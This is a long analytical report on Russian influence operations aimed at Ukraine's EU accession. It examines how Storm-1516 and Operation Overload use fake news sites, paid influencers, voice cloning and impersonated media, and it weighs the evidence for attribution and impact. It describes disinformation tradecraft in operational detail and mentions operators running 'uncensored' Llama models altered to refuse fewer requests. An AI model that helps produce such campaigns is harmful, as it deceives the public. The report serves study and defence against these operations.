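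The joint study of June 2026 applies the same kind of analysis to one subject, Ukraine's accession to the EU. The CCD sorted the stories aimed at Ukrainians into four blocks:

1. The EU prolongs the war to weaken Russia. This makes the EU, instead of the invader, responsible for Ukrainian deaths.
2. EU members want to partition Ukraine. Examples include invented Franco-British plans, a Romanian occupation of Bukovyna, and "Operation Turul", a supposed Hungarian plan to take Transcarpathia.
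3. Integration is a disguise for external control. Operators present reforms as orders from Brussels that will hurt ordinary people. A bill on taxing digital platforms was the subject of a sustained campaign.
4. Ukraine is incompatible with EU values. These stories exaggerate real problems with reform and quote European officials out of context.

The EEAS grouped the stories aimed at EU audiences under three themes: values, leaders and people, and money. For the first theme, operators spread large amounts of content that exploits a society's existing divisions. Stories about leaders and people portray Ukrainian leaders as corrupt and ordinary Ukrainians as dangerous. Stories about money claim that Ukraine misuses aid and that helping it makes Europeans poorer and less safe.

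Few of these ideas are specific to Ukraine. In its report on 2025, the EEAS lists claims that EU membership brings hardship and a loss of sovereignty, which it also found in operations against Moldova.

The EEAS based its part of the study on about 80 incidents that concern either accession or "themes that are relevant to it". This criterion is loose, so the figure is not a count of stories about EU membership. The study names Storm-1516 among the main vectors of attempts to sabotage accession, although Storm-1516's content does not explicitly mention it. A story about a corrupt Ukrainian president may well make accession less popular, but it would serve Russia even if Ukraine had never applied.

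War on Fakes, a Russian state-linked site that poses as a fact-checker, discusses accession openly. It purported to debunk a statement by Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, to claim that Ukraine could join only through corruption.

The CCD's 244,000 publications probably include ordinary coverage of accession too, since it singled out only 2,660 of the sources behind them as showing signs of inauthentic behaviour, such as synchronised posting. (Another passage gives 2,680 for a slightly shorter period.)

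### Why more effort may go to audiences abroad

EEAS and CCD cite two polling results to support their view that Russia is putting more effort into foreign audiences because Ukrainians already firmly support EU membership. Transparency International Ukraine reported that three quarters of Ukrainians support joining the EU, which fits this explanation well because so large a majority is hard to overturn. A Eurobarometer survey of EU citizens found that Ukraine was the most favoured candidate for accession. This is weaker support, since being the most popular candidate hardly suggests that EU opinion of Ukraine is vulnerable. The result is also only a ranking, so Ukraine could come first even if large minorities, or majorities in some countries, opposed its membership.

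The EU-wide average may not matter much. Every member state must agree before a country can join, so Russia would need to change only one government's position to block accession. A better test of the explanation would compare polls in individual countries with the amount of Russian content aimed at each, but EEAS and CCD don't provide this.

The EEAS report also gives no figures for the shift itself. Its summary refers to a "growing" share of resources, but the fuller discussion says only that a "significant" share "appears to be directed" abroad. Polls cannot show how Russia divides its budget. The explanation for the shift is plausible, but nobody has yet publicly measured the shift.

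Targeting Ukrainians can also be worthwhile even when national support for membership is high. The CCD worries about doubts building up among people who are tired of the war, poor, or reliant on Telegram and short videos for news, though it does not expect support to collapse suddenly. Support in these groups could fall while the national average stayed at three quarters for a long time.

### Telling manipulation from criticism

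The corruption stories raise the hardest problem for analysts, because Ukraine does have serious corruption. In November 2025, Ukraine's own anti-corruption bureau announced an investigation into about $100 million in kickbacks connected with the state nuclear company, Energoatom. Journalists who report on that case and politicians who cite it as a reason to delay accession are taking part in a legitimate debate.

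FIMI is defined by behaviour, so checking whether such a story is true does not settle whether it counts as FIMI. In a foreword to the joint study, Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelenskyy's office, recalls that Sefton Delmer, a British propagandist in the Second World War, mixed roughly 80% fact with 20% disinformation.

If a hundred accounts posing as German pensioners post an accurate article about Energoatom within the same minute, they are engaged in manipulation, even though the article is honest journalism. A real pensioner who then shares the article is taking part in ordinary debate. EEAS and CCD recommend that reports to platforms set out the evidence of coordination, the links between accounts on different platforms, the history of the actors and the likely risk.

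According to the EEAS's *New joint report exposes desperate Russian attempts to derail Ukraine’s journey*, an online summary of the study, the task is to distinguish real debates about reform and corruption from Russian attempts to imitate them. This is easiest with fake accounts and forged documents, and much harder with real people who speak under their own names.

The study cites Anatolii Sharii, a sanctioned Ukrainian video blogger who argued that using frozen Russian assets for Ukraine would burden European taxpayers, damage the EU's financial system and expose its divisions. EEAS and CCD call his conclusions speculative and treat him as a pseudo-expert who spreads Russian propaganda. But Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, also warned of serious financial and legal risks from using the assets. The case that Sharii is part of an operation therefore has to rest on his record and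 on how regularly his channel appears alongside Russian ones, not on this argument alone.

The boundary is even harder to draw once a claim has spread. The CCD warns that local commentators may repeat a Russian story without knowing or mentioning where it came from. They are then expressing their own opinion, even if a Russian operation helped to form it. The CCD recommends tracing how the claim reached them as well as correcting it.

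## Storm-1516: staged videos, fake news sites and paid influencers

Storm-1516 has been more successful than any other Russian operation at getting real people to repeat its stories. Its operators make a video, often place it on a website that imitates a news outlet, and pass it to influencers with large followings on X. Most of the stories accuse Ukrainian or European leaders of corruption or other crimes.

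### The cartel video

Sometime between January 2025 and May 2026, Storm-1516 circulated a video claiming that Ukraine had resold weapons from its European partners to drug cartels in Colombia. EEAS and CCD describe the video in their joint study.

The accusation was old. The CCD traced a Mexican version to 1 August 2022, when Russian media and Telegram channels cited a Mexican broadcaster, Milenio Televisión, for the false story that the Gulf cartel had bought Ukrainian weapons, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine refutes Tucker Carlson’s false claims on arms sales to Mexican cartels*. Euronews later checked a similar Mexican television report about rocket launchers, in Khatsenkova's *Are weapons sent to Ukraine ending up in the hands of drug cartels?* (2023). The American commentator Tucker Carlson also repeated the accusation but admitted that he couldn't prove it. Many people who saw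 the Storm-1516 video had therefore probably heard a similar claim before, which would have made the video easier to believe.

Storm-1516 moved the story to Colombia and replaced the American weapons Carlson had talked about with European ones. The change made the story more useful against European governments, which by 2025 were paying for most of Ukraine's military aid.

The operators put the logo of a nonexistent "Freedom Podcast" on the video, which EEAS and CCD think was meant to make it look authentic. An invented podcast has an advantage over a stolen BBC logo because no newsroom can issue a denial. But it also has no reputation, so viewers have little reason to trust it unless someone they already follow shares the clip.

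Influencer accounts that had promoted earlier Storm-1516 stories shared the video, which reached more than two million views. EEAS and CCD don't say who posted it first, how many accounts shared it, how many of the views came from real people, or whether the operators used AI to make the video.

Ukraine had already denied Carlson's version. Foreign ministry spokesman Heorhii Tykhyi said that Ukraine tracks every piece of equipment it receives and that no American inspection had found misuse, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s MFA refutes Tucker Carlson’s lies about alleged arms resale*. His claim about tracking was too strong, because the Pentagon's inspector general reported in January 2024 that inventories were overdue for more than $1 billion worth of sensitive American equipment in Ukraine. But overdue inventories are not evidence that weapons were smuggled, let alone that the Ukrainian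 government sold them to Colombian cartels.

### From an anonymous account to an influencer

The first stages of the cartel video's spread are not public, but VIGINUM reconstructed how such stories usually spread from 77 Storm-1516 operations carried out up to 5 March 2025. The operators either post a story from a throwaway account or pay someone else to post it. They often also get a foreign news site to carry it, so that later posts can cite the site as the source. Pro-Russian accounts and other Russian operations then spread it further.

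A fake news site lets people who share a false story link to what looks like a well-known publication. One story claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought a property in the United States for $29 million. It came from a copy of Page Six, the New York Post's gossip section. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, found that the copy had been created only days before the article appeared, but few readers would check how old the website was. BBC Verify traced the campaign to Storm-1516.

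Storm-1516 previously relied on Telegram channels to spread its stories, but in 2025 it increasingly used what the EEAS calls a network of "contracted influencers". While pro-Russian Telegram channels mostly reach their own followers, influencers on X can reach people who have never looked for Russian news, with posts that don't need to mention Russia.

Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)*, a study of the operation's attacks on Moldova, found that the accounts were a mixture of real pro-Russian influencers, fake journalists and anonymous accounts posing as news sites. It also found fan accounts for famous people, including Ivanka Trump, which systematically passed the stories on to millions of followers.

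Bloomberg's investigation of April 2026 identified more than 190 Storm-1516 stories since August 2023, and an X account called Johnny Midnight had posted almost 60 of them, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). The account has more than 630,000 followers, and its paid blue tick makes its posts more visible. Nobody has publicly identified its owner. X banned the account after Bloomberg asked about it, then reinstated it a week later without explanation.

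The word "contracted" implies payment, but the EEAS doesn't identify any contracts or payment amounts. Some influencers may not know who is ultimately paying them. Others may not need to be paid, because scandalous stories bring them followers and X shares advertising revenue with popular accounts.

The same influencers promote the Foundation to Battle Injustice, the sanctioned organisation that published the fake cryptocurrency investigation. The Foundation and Storm-1516 attack many of the same people, especially the leaders of Moldova, Ukraine, Germany and Armenia. The Foundation mainly publishes long written "investigations", while Storm-1516 is best known for short videos. Bloomberg suggests that the Foundation may also produce some of Storm-1516's material.

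### Why the operation needs 453 websites

The EEAS counted five website networks that Storm-1516 created in 2025, with 453 sites in total. Four were for national audiences, one each for Germans, Americans, French and Moldovans, and the fifth was for a general audience.

Most of the sites pose as news outlets that don't exist. Others copy real media or institutions, and a few pretend to belong to political campaigns or governments. *Disinformation update*, a gnidaproject newsletter that follows the operation, lists copies of a French army recruitment site (March 2024), Kamala Harris's campaign site (September 2024) and German politician Friedrich Merz's site (May 2025).

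Many of these sites only republish rewritten news. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company Recorded Future, examined 35 sites for American readers that the operators had registered on the same day in January 2025, and found that 29 of them did nothing else. The other six had carried the operators' own fabrications or been mentioned on social media.

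The operators register the idle sites in batches and let them fill up with ordinary news, including entertainment and technology. When they need somewhere to publish a fabrication, they can choose a site that already has months of articles on it. Registering a site costs only a few dollars, so the operators lose little if a hosting company closes one.

Some of Storm-1516's work is careless. Recorded Future found a group of sites posing as a fact-checking organisation called Truefact, with pages in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the operation had not used before. On several of the sites, the operators had left the template's original name, "The World Times", at the top of the page.

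By September 2025, Recorded Future had found roughly 300 new sites that year, including 141 that posed as French media. The EEAS's figure of 453 covers the full year, so the two counts are compatible, though they may use different criteria. Neither count measures how many people visited the sites, and someone who watches a video on X may never open the page that is supposed to be its source.

The EEAS also found that the operation's sources almost doubled their output in 2025. It doesn't say whether it counted articles, videos or posts, which matters because doubling the number of articles takes very little work with a language model. Bloomberg's count of stories is a better guide to the work behind the main fabrications. Bloomberg found twice as many in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and new ones were appearing almost daily by the end of March.

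### Where AI comes in and where people do the work

AI writes most of the filler. Recorded Future found articles on the American sites that a language model had rewritten from news organisations and tabloids in several countries. The operators also use AI to make logos for the sites, clone voices and alter or generate video.

Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025) reports that the operation's early videos, from late 2023, featured real people posing as whistleblowers, and that by early 2024 the operators were using AI-generated characters and deepfakes. They also kept using actors. VIGINUM found both deepfakes and amateur actors in the operations it studied, which ran into 2025, and the EEAS still describes "staged" videos about aid to Ukraine.

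The operators have to use AI to clone Zelenskyy's voice when a story depends on him saying something, but an amateur with a script can play an unknown nurse or former employee. Filming a real person also avoids the defects that give away a synthetic face. The operators can film real places too. Before the Moldovan election, they used footage of polling stations, which gave a false story a real setting.

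Speed can matter more than either. When Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau announced its investigation into the state nuclear company in November 2025, Storm-1516 quickly released a video that copied the bureau's official style and gave a false account of what investigators had found. People already believed there was a scandal because of the real announcement, so Storm-1516 only had to add a false detail.

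#### The operators' own language models

Recorded Future concluded that the operators were probably running two modified versions of Llama 3, a language model that Meta allows anyone to download. Both were based on the version with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small enough to run on a single good graphics card. Both were also "uncensored", meaning that someone had altered them to refuse fewer requests.

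Because the operators run Meta's model on their own server in Moscow, Meta cannot see their requests or cut off their access, as OpenAI can with customers who use its models for propaganda. The operators give up some quality, since better models were available from American companies, but rewriting a news article with a pro-Russian slant is an easy task.

Part of the evidence that they host their own models is a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with language models. Recorded Future found the page in March 2025 on a domain connected with John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia. It is good evidence that someone connected with the domain had set up a private chatbot, but it can't show which model the chatbot used or whether that model wrote the articles. Recorded Future therefore says only that the operation was "likely" using the two Llama models.

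#### What AI did for DCWeekly

DCWeekly, a site linked to the operation, posed as a news outlet in Washington. In September 2023, it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025), an article in PNAS Nexus, measured the effect of AI by comparing what the site published before and after the change.

They found that DCWeekly published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects after it adopted AI. They then ran a survey experiment in which people read and judged articles from both periods. The articles from the AI period were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

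The finding that AI increased DCWeekly's output is more convincing than the finding that it widened the site's range of subjects. The study covers only DCWeekly and does not compare it with a similar site that did not use AI, so other events could explain some of the change. For example, the war between Israel and Hamas began only weeks after DCWeekly adopted AI and would have given any news site new subjects to cover.

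The survey is also limited because its participants read the articles at the researchers' request. Outside the survey, almost nobody has to read DCWeekly, and an article can't persuade people who never see it. The experiment tested written articles, so its result can't be applied to the videos that account for most of Storm-1516's reach.

### Germany, France and the next election

Ukraine remains the main target. More than 40% of the stories in Bloomberg's count were about it, and another third were about elections in other countries. Many of the stories about Ukraine concern the Zelenskyy family's wealth. In one, the president had bought his mother a $3.2 million flat in Dubai's Burj Khalifa, and an Iranian drone had then hit it. In another, made to look like a BBC report, a stolen Cézanne was hanging in his office.

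In 2025, the operation increasingly targeted the countries paying for Ukraine's defence. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, counted 34 Storm-1516 claims aimed at Germany and France between January 2025 and February 2026, which drew 274 million views. Vlahčević Lisinski, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, cites these figures and attributes them to the fall in American aid. Germany had become Ukraine's largest military donor, and President Macron was one of Ukraine's most prominent supporters.

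That explanation is reasonable, but elections also explain part of the pattern. Recorded Future attributed 94 German sites to the operation in connection with the February 2025 election. VIGINUM had already found Storm-1516 attacking European leaders around elections in earlier years, when the United States was still sending large amounts of aid. NewsGuard's figures begin in January 2025, so they can't show how much the number of claims rose.

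The operation has since turned to other elections. Several dozen of the stories Bloomberg found were aimed at Hungary around the time of its election. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 campaigns against Armenia since spring 2025, with stories on subjects ranging from assassinations to marriage scandals.

The published counts of Storm-1516's work use different units and periods, so they can't be added together:

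| Source of the count | What was counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGINUM | Information operations | 2023 to 5 March 2025 | 77 |
| Bloomberg | Fabricated stories | August 2023 to April 2026 | More than 190 |
| NewsGuard | False claims aimed at Germany and France | January 2025 to February 2026 | 34 |
| DFRLab | Campaigns against Armenia | Spring 2025 to July 2026 | 45 |

On any of these counts, Storm-1516 produces far fewer main stories than Overload, but it puts more effort into distributing each one.

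By NewsGuard's count, Storm-1516 has also overtaken Russia's official media in new false claims about the war. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) reports that NewsGuard attributed 24 such claims to Storm-1516 in 2025, compared with 15 to RT and Sputnik combined. These figures count separate claims, not articles or viewers. RT and Sputnik publish constantly, but much of their material repeats or slants existing stories, while Storm-1516 specialises in inventing new ones.

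Storm-1516 usually attacks named leaders and leaves stories about refugees to Overload. EEAS and CCD found an exception in April 2026, when Storm-1516 attributed invented figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, to portray Ukrainians as the main perpetrators of sexual crimes in the EU.

### Who runs Storm-1516

The operation has several names because several organisations discovered parts of it separately. Microsoft calls it Storm-1516, using "Storm" for groups it has not yet fully identified. Recorded Future calls it CopyCop, and the EEAS has also called it False Façade. The EEAS and Recorded Future treat Storm-1516 and CopyCop as the same operation, but VIGINUM treats them as two operations that coordinate and sometimes overlap. The disagreement matters for assigning responsibility, because the person who runs the websites may not be the person who orders the videos.

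Investigators have made the following claims about the people and organisations involved:

| Person or organisation | Alleged role | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| John Mark Dougan | Runs the websites and sometimes prepares content | Recorded Future |
| Centre for Geopolitical Expertise, Moscow | Prepares deepfakes and other fabrications | Recorded Future |
| Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence | Paid for servers and AI tools | Ukrainian intelligence, cited by Bloomberg |
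| Yury Khoroshenky, alleged GRU officer | Coordinates the operation | Ukrainian intelligence, cited by Bloomberg |
| Sergei Kiriyenko, senior Kremlin official | Directs Russia's wider information war against the West | Two European intelligence officials, cited by Bloomberg |

The evidence against Dougan is the easiest for outsiders to check. Recorded Future found one of the Truefact sites on a server in Russia that also hosted several of his personal projects. In 2024, after The New York Times connected him with a group of fake American news sites, he said he owned them but denied that they belonged to a Russian influence operation (Recorded Future, 2024).

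The evidence about the GRU is harder to assess because much of it comes from intelligence services. VIGINUM confirmed from open sources that people and organisations close to the Russian government were involved. It was more cautious about Khoroshenky. Although it obtained additional information about him, it called him only a "potential" officer of Unit 29155 and noted that others had publicly accused him of financing and coordinating the operation. Ukrainian intelligence may well be right about the payments, but it has an interest in making the accusation, and outsiders can't inspect its sources.

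Microsoft instead describes Storm-1516 as a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" that Yevgeny Prigozhin financed. Recorded Future said in 2024 that it had found no evidence for this beyond the promotion of Prigozhin's Foundation to Battle Injustice. This origin would be compatible with a link to the GRU, since former employees of Prigozhin could have gone to work for the GRU after his death in August 2023.

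A shared network of influencers is weak evidence of who made a story, because if influencers are for hire, different Russian operations can use the same ones. REST Media, an anonymous "analytical" site, used Storm-1516's network for months, so researchers suspected Dougan. gnidaproject's *Disinformation update* explained that later findings pointed to someone else.

#### Why the EEAS still writes "non-attributed"

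When VIGINUM published its findings in May 2025, the French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) described Storm-1516 as a group that Russia had created for its information war. The EU has sanctioned Dougan, the Centre for Geopolitical Expertise and, in July 2025, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yet in March 2026, the EEAS still described Storm-1516 as "non-attributed" and "Russia-aligned".

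The EEAS doesn't explain why, but its procedures suggest a reason. Sanctions apply to people and organisations, and all member state governments have to agree to them. Sanctioning Dougan means the EU holds him responsible for harmful activity, but it doesn't by itself establish that the Russian state directs everything analysts file under Storm-1516, including websites, actors, influencers and perhaps several groups of organisers.

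The "non-attributed" label has nonetheless become difficult to defend. In June 2026, EEAS and CCD wrote that the operation was linked to the sanctioned Centre and "at least partially coordinated via a GRU unit", citing a German government press conference. These links would normally make the operation state-linked, but they left it in the unattributed layer. Most likely, the EEAS was willing to repeat Germany's conclusion but had not made a formal attribution of its own. The label therefore describes the EEAS's position and does not imply serious doubt about Russian involvement.

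### Little impact or real engagement?

In its chapter on trends, the EEAS says that AI videos used by Storm-1516 and Overload have little impact and limited engagement because average viewers can easily recognise them as fake. This is hard to reconcile with its chapter on individual operations, where it calls Storm-1516 the only operation "capable of generating organic engagement" and entering real public debate.

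Both could be true if most of the videos fail and a few succeed. The EEAS says that Storm-1516 content "on average" reaches between 5,000 and 4 million views, which is a range, not an average, but shows how uneven the results are. A video with 5,000 views has failed by the standards of X. The cartel video, with more than two million, was among the successes.

Even so, the first statement is too sweeping for Storm-1516. Recorded Future found that its stories "regularly" got high rates of organic engagement, and NewsGuard's figures for Germany and France average about 8 million views per claim. That is twice the top of the EEAS's range, probably because NewsGuard added up the views of many posts about the same claim. The EEAS's description fits Overload better, and the EEAS may have made the mistake by discussing the two operations together.

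Even a video that looks fake can spread. Someone who already believes that Zelenskyy is corrupt may share a clumsy video because it fits that belief. People who want to mock the video also add to its views, so the view count doesn't distinguish them from those who believe it.

Paid influencers make the numbers even harder to interpret. If Storm-1516 pays an influencer to post a video and 500 real followers reply, the replies are organic even though the post was not. Fake accounts that like one another's posts don't produce organic replies like these. Storm-1516 probably does better than the other operations mainly because it pays influencers to reach audiences they already have. Its use of AI can't explain the difference, since Overload also uses AI heavily.

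The clearest case of a story entering politics is from November 2023, before most of the operation's AI videos. The false story was that associates of Zelenskyy had bought two yachts for $75 million with stolen military aid. The brokers denied the sale, but JD Vance, then a senator and now the US vice president, repeated the claim when explaining why he opposed further support for Ukraine. EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* notes that he voted against an aid package on 6 December. Vance had opposed aid long before then, so the story gave him another argument but is unlikely to have changed his vote.

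Russia wanted Viktor Orbán to win Hungary's April 2026 election, but he lost in a landslide despite dozens of Storm-1516 stories and his governing party's campaign against Ukraine. Vlahčević Lisinski concludes that Hungarians saw through the lies. However, some may have believed them and voted on prices or corruption at home instead, and neither the election result nor the view counts can show how many did.

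## Operation Overload: cloned voices and impersonated media

In February 2026, accounts on X and TikTok posted videos in which American actors seemed to call for Ukraine to make peace on Russia's terms. Nikki Blonsky appeared to ask viewers to pressure President Zelenskyy, and Gabriella Pizzolo appeared to accuse European leaders of committing tax fraud to support Kyiv. The posts carried the hashtag #HollywoodAgainstZelensky. *Deepfake celebrity videos used to pressure Europe over Ukraine* (Paternoster and Schumann, 2026) found no evidence that the actors had said any of this.

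The EEAS and CCD attribute the campaign to Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned operation also called Matryoshka. It mostly makes short videos that imitate news outlets, universities and security services. The celebrity videos appeared too late to be counted in the EEAS's 2025 figures, but they use the same voice cloning that the EEAS saw in Overload's work that year.

The original recordings came from Cameo, a website where fans pay celebrities to record personal greetings. These greetings are useful to forgers because the celebrity looks straight into the camera and talks informally. The Pizzolo video opens with her real greeting, then cuts to images of the war while a manipulated voice makes the accusations. Because her face is no longer on screen, the operators did not have to match her lips to the new words.

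The CCD ran the videos through deepfake-detection services and concluded that AI had generated them, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026). That conclusion is too broad for the Pizzolo video, which contains real footage of her. The EEAS and CCD later described the videos more precisely as Cameo videos with "audio deepfakes" laid over them.

Euronews' fact-checkers found Pizzolo's original greeting on Cameo. This is better evidence than a detection score, because anyone can compare the two clips. The fact-checkers also found that at least ten accounts had shared the videos within two hours, with identical or nearly identical captions. Several were new and had never posted before. None of the videos appeared on the actors' verified accounts.

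Antibot4Navalny, a collective that studies Russian bot networks, recognised Matryoshka's methods, but as far as its researchers knew, the operators had never before used a hashtag to spread their videos or tried to create a real event. They invited people to a "flash mob against Zelenskyy" on Hollywood Boulevard. The accounts also promoted a campaign website that didn't work and that nobody had registered.

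Russian propagandists had used Cameo before. In 2023, according to The Record, Microsoft found seven videos in which Elijah Wood, Mike Tyson and others urged someone called "Vladimir" to seek help for substance abuse. The celebrities had apparently recorded these words for a paying customer, and a Russia-aligned group then presented them as messages to Zelenskyy. With voice cloning, operators can use any existing greeting and write their own script, so they no longer need a request that an actor would agree to read.

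### How the operators build a story

In January 2024, Antibot4Navalny and the news agency AFP exposed Matryoshka, a campaign on X. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates online manipulation, then found the same material circulating on Telegram and in emails to newsrooms. It named the whole effort Operation Overload, which is also known as Storm-1679.

A typical video has a real outlet's logo, captions in that outlet's style and footage from another source. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024) examined one with the Euronews logo that supposedly showed police arresting a Ukrainian refugee. The footage came from a video Gdańsk city police published in 2021, and the person arrested was Polish. Another video, with the BBC's logo, claimed that Andriy Yermak, then head of Zelenskyy's office, had paid $27 million for a place on Time magazine's list of 100 influential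 people. It included invented quotations from a former NATO secretary general and from researchers at the investigative group Bellingcat.

Some of the stories are absurd. In a fake Al Jazeera report, a Ukrainian refugee burned down a DNA testing centre after learning that he was only 8% Ukrainian. The quality of the videos varies. Some still carry the watermark of a free editing program, while others end with credits naming real employees of Le Figaro or the French broadcaster RFI.

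The operators often surround one story with several kinds of forgery, which CheckFirst calls "content amalgamation". One week after an F-16 fighter jet crashed in Ukraine on 26 August 2024, newsrooms received a doctored photograph of a mural that showed a smoking F-16, along with fake Instagram screenshots in which Fox News, the New York Post and CNN seemed to report on the mural. *Operation Overload Activity Update September 2024* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and Kuster, 2024) cites this as an example of how quickly the operators can respond to news. A journalist checking the photograph would find seemingly independent coverage made by the same people.

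Overload's operators were already using cloned voices in summer 2024, before the wider move to cloning in 2025. They imitated Elon Musk, among others, for a series of fake documentaries about the Paris Olympics. By early 2025 they were also manipulating the voices and images of experts, according to *Stolen voices* (2025) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. An unknown professor can be more useful to a forger than a film star, because viewers who have never heard the professor speak can't tell that the voice is wrong, and the university's name gives them a reason to trust it.

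The operators used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions between September 2024 and spring 2025, according to CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, which summarizes its June 2025 report with the research group Reset Tech. In many of the fakes, the operators accused Ukrainian refugees of planning crimes, and they made the danger look official by issuing fake warnings from security services in several EU countries and the United Kingdom.

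### Seeders and amplifiers

On X and Bluesky, the operators use two sets of fake accounts. "Seeder" accounts post a video, and "amplifier" accounts repost it. The reposts make the video look popular and hide where it came from, because most viewers will see a repost rather than the original.

The text of a post is usually one sentence summarising the story, according to Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*. It also tags news organisations to notify them.

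Many of the X accounts used in the early campaigns belonged to real people who had abandoned them or lost them to hackers. Because Bluesky was new, the operators were able to open accounts there in the names of real academics and minor public figures who had not yet joined.

The EEAS found that the operators divide their audiences by platform, posting mainly in Western European languages on X and in Eastern European languages on Telegram. X remained their main platform in 2025, but they used Telegram noticeably more than before.

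### More videos, and the tools behind them

The EEAS estimates that Overload's operators made more than 700 videos in 2025. They published every day, up to 20 videos in one day. They prepare for major elections months ahead and react to breaking stories within a day or two.

Earlier counts suggest that the operation's output was already rising. CheckFirst and Reset Tech found 150 videos from June 2023 to July 2024 and 367 from September 2024 to May 2025, according to WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*.

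| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckFirst and Reset Tech | Videos | June 2023 to July 2024 | 150 | 11 |
| CheckFirst and Reset Tech | Videos | September 2024 to May 2025 | 367 | 41 |
| ISD | All content | January to March 2025 | 135 | 45 |
| EEAS | Videos | 2025 | More than 700 | At least 58 |

The first two rows are the most comparable because they come from the same researchers, and they show output almost quadrupling. Better detection may explain part of the increase, since the researchers knew what to look for by the second period. But easier production probably explains much of it. Most of the later videos used AI, and cloning a famous person's voice can save hours of searching for footage in which they say something useful.

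The researchers identified one of the image tools as Flux, a text-to-image generator from Black Forest Labs. The pictures they examined had no metadata, the hidden information in a file that can record which program made it. They had to rely on the pictures themselves, which is less certain.

Black Forest Labs told WIRED that preventing misuse would take several layers of protection, as well as cooperation with platforms and authorities. The company can't prevent it alone because anyone can download some versions of Flux and run them privately. Storm-1516's operators seem to have set up their own language models, while Overload's have relied on tools available to any consumer.

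### "Please check": the emails to newsrooms

Since at least August 2023, the operators have also emailed fact-checkers and journalists links to their fakes, mostly on Telegram. The emails claim to come from concerned citizens and have subject lines such as "Please check". On X, fake accounts post similar requests. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a summary of its first report, counts nearly 2,400 such posts, aimed at more than 800 organisations.

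The most obvious purpose is to waste time that the recipients could spend on other work. A forger can make a video in an afternoon, but a fact-checker may have to find the original footage, contact the outlet and the people quoted, and write an article.

In September 2024, Atanasova and colleagues published an analysis of the operators' contact list, which contained 245 addresses. About 11% belonged to named individuals and the rest were general inboxes. Many belonged to French media, but the list also included Detector Media in Ukraine and an address at rnbo.gov.ua, the domain of Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council. The operators were therefore sending fakes to the CCD's parent body, if not to the CCD itself.

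The researchers estimated that the operators sent 71,000 emails between January and September 2024. They multiplied the number of emails CheckFirst had received by the number of addresses on the list, which implies about 290 different messages. The estimate is rough because it assumes that every message went to every address. This assumption is reasonable, since the organisations that shared their emails had mostly received identical ones. For September 2024 to spring 2025, CheckFirst instead reports the number of emails it recorded, which was more than 700.

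The operators seem to want publicity as well as to waste recipients' time. In February 2024, a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one of the emails and explained what was wrong with the stories. The sender thanked CORRECTIV and asked whether its work could be "seen by as many people as possible". Atanasova and colleagues take this as proof that the operators want publicity even from an article that calls their story false. A single reply is thin evidence for a whole operation's strategy, but this interpretation fits the operators' practice of tagging news organisations in their posts.

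Fact-checkers did give them that publicity. The researchers found 250 articles by fact-checking organisations and other media about a sample of about 50 fakes. Some fakes attracted dozens of articles because organisations in different countries checked them without coordinating. Ukrainian fact-checkers, including StopFake and VoxUkraine, were among the most active from the start.

SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that the operation affects fact-checkers in Southeast Europe much less than it used to, because they now recognise the emails and have better digital security. This is the fact-checkers' own assessment, and they are well placed to know how they spend their time. A small newsroom that has never heard of Overload may still spend a day checking one of its videos.

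### Ukraine's smaller share

Ukraine's share of Overload's impersonation videos fell in 2025 because nearly half of them were about Moldova and Armenia. Recorded Future (2025) dates the operation's activity against Moldova to at least April, five months before the parliamentary election there. According to the EEAS, Overload produced little about Armenia until July, but Armenia became its main target after Moldova voted.

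The number of videos about Ukraine may still have risen. By the counts above, the operation's monthly video output in 2025 was more than five times that of 2023–24, so the number about Ukraine would have fallen only if Ukraine's share had dropped by more than about four fifths. The EEAS reports no drop close to that size, though the comparison is rough because different researchers made the two counts.

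Anti-Ukrainian stories also appear in campaigns against other countries. The EEAS lists anti-Ukrainian rhetoric first among the themes the operators adapt to each place, along with election interference, security threats and attacks on political leaders.

### How far the videos travel

The EEAS found that accounts already known to belong to the operation do almost all of the reposting. Most of the videos therefore circulate among fake accounts and never reach a real audience. The finding is partly circular, since researchers identify amplifier accounts because they repost Overload's videos. But an ordinary user who shared one video would not look like part of the network, so researchers should still have seen any large-scale sharing by real people.

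ISD reached a similar conclusion by studying individual posts. Most of the 135 items it found in the first quarter of 2025 got little attention beyond bots. The exception was a fake video about USAID, the American aid agency, paying celebrities who had visited Ukraine. It reached 4.2 million views, and real accounts with no connection to the network had reposted it. Joseph Bodnar of ISD told The Washington Post that if one video in 100 gets traction, "that's a win."

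He is right that the operators can tolerate many failures when each video costs so little. But a single success in 135 is too little data to estimate how often they will succeed.

The second quarter brought no comparable success, according to ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025). Platforms quickly removed most of the posts, and the rest showed no sign of spreading among real users. The operators had also started using TikTok, where they used AI-generated profile pictures to pose as journalists from Euronews, Reuters and France 24. Some TikTok videos had ten times as many likes as views, according to the Odessa Journal's summary of ISD's findings, so the operators had almost certainly bought the likes or produced them with bots.

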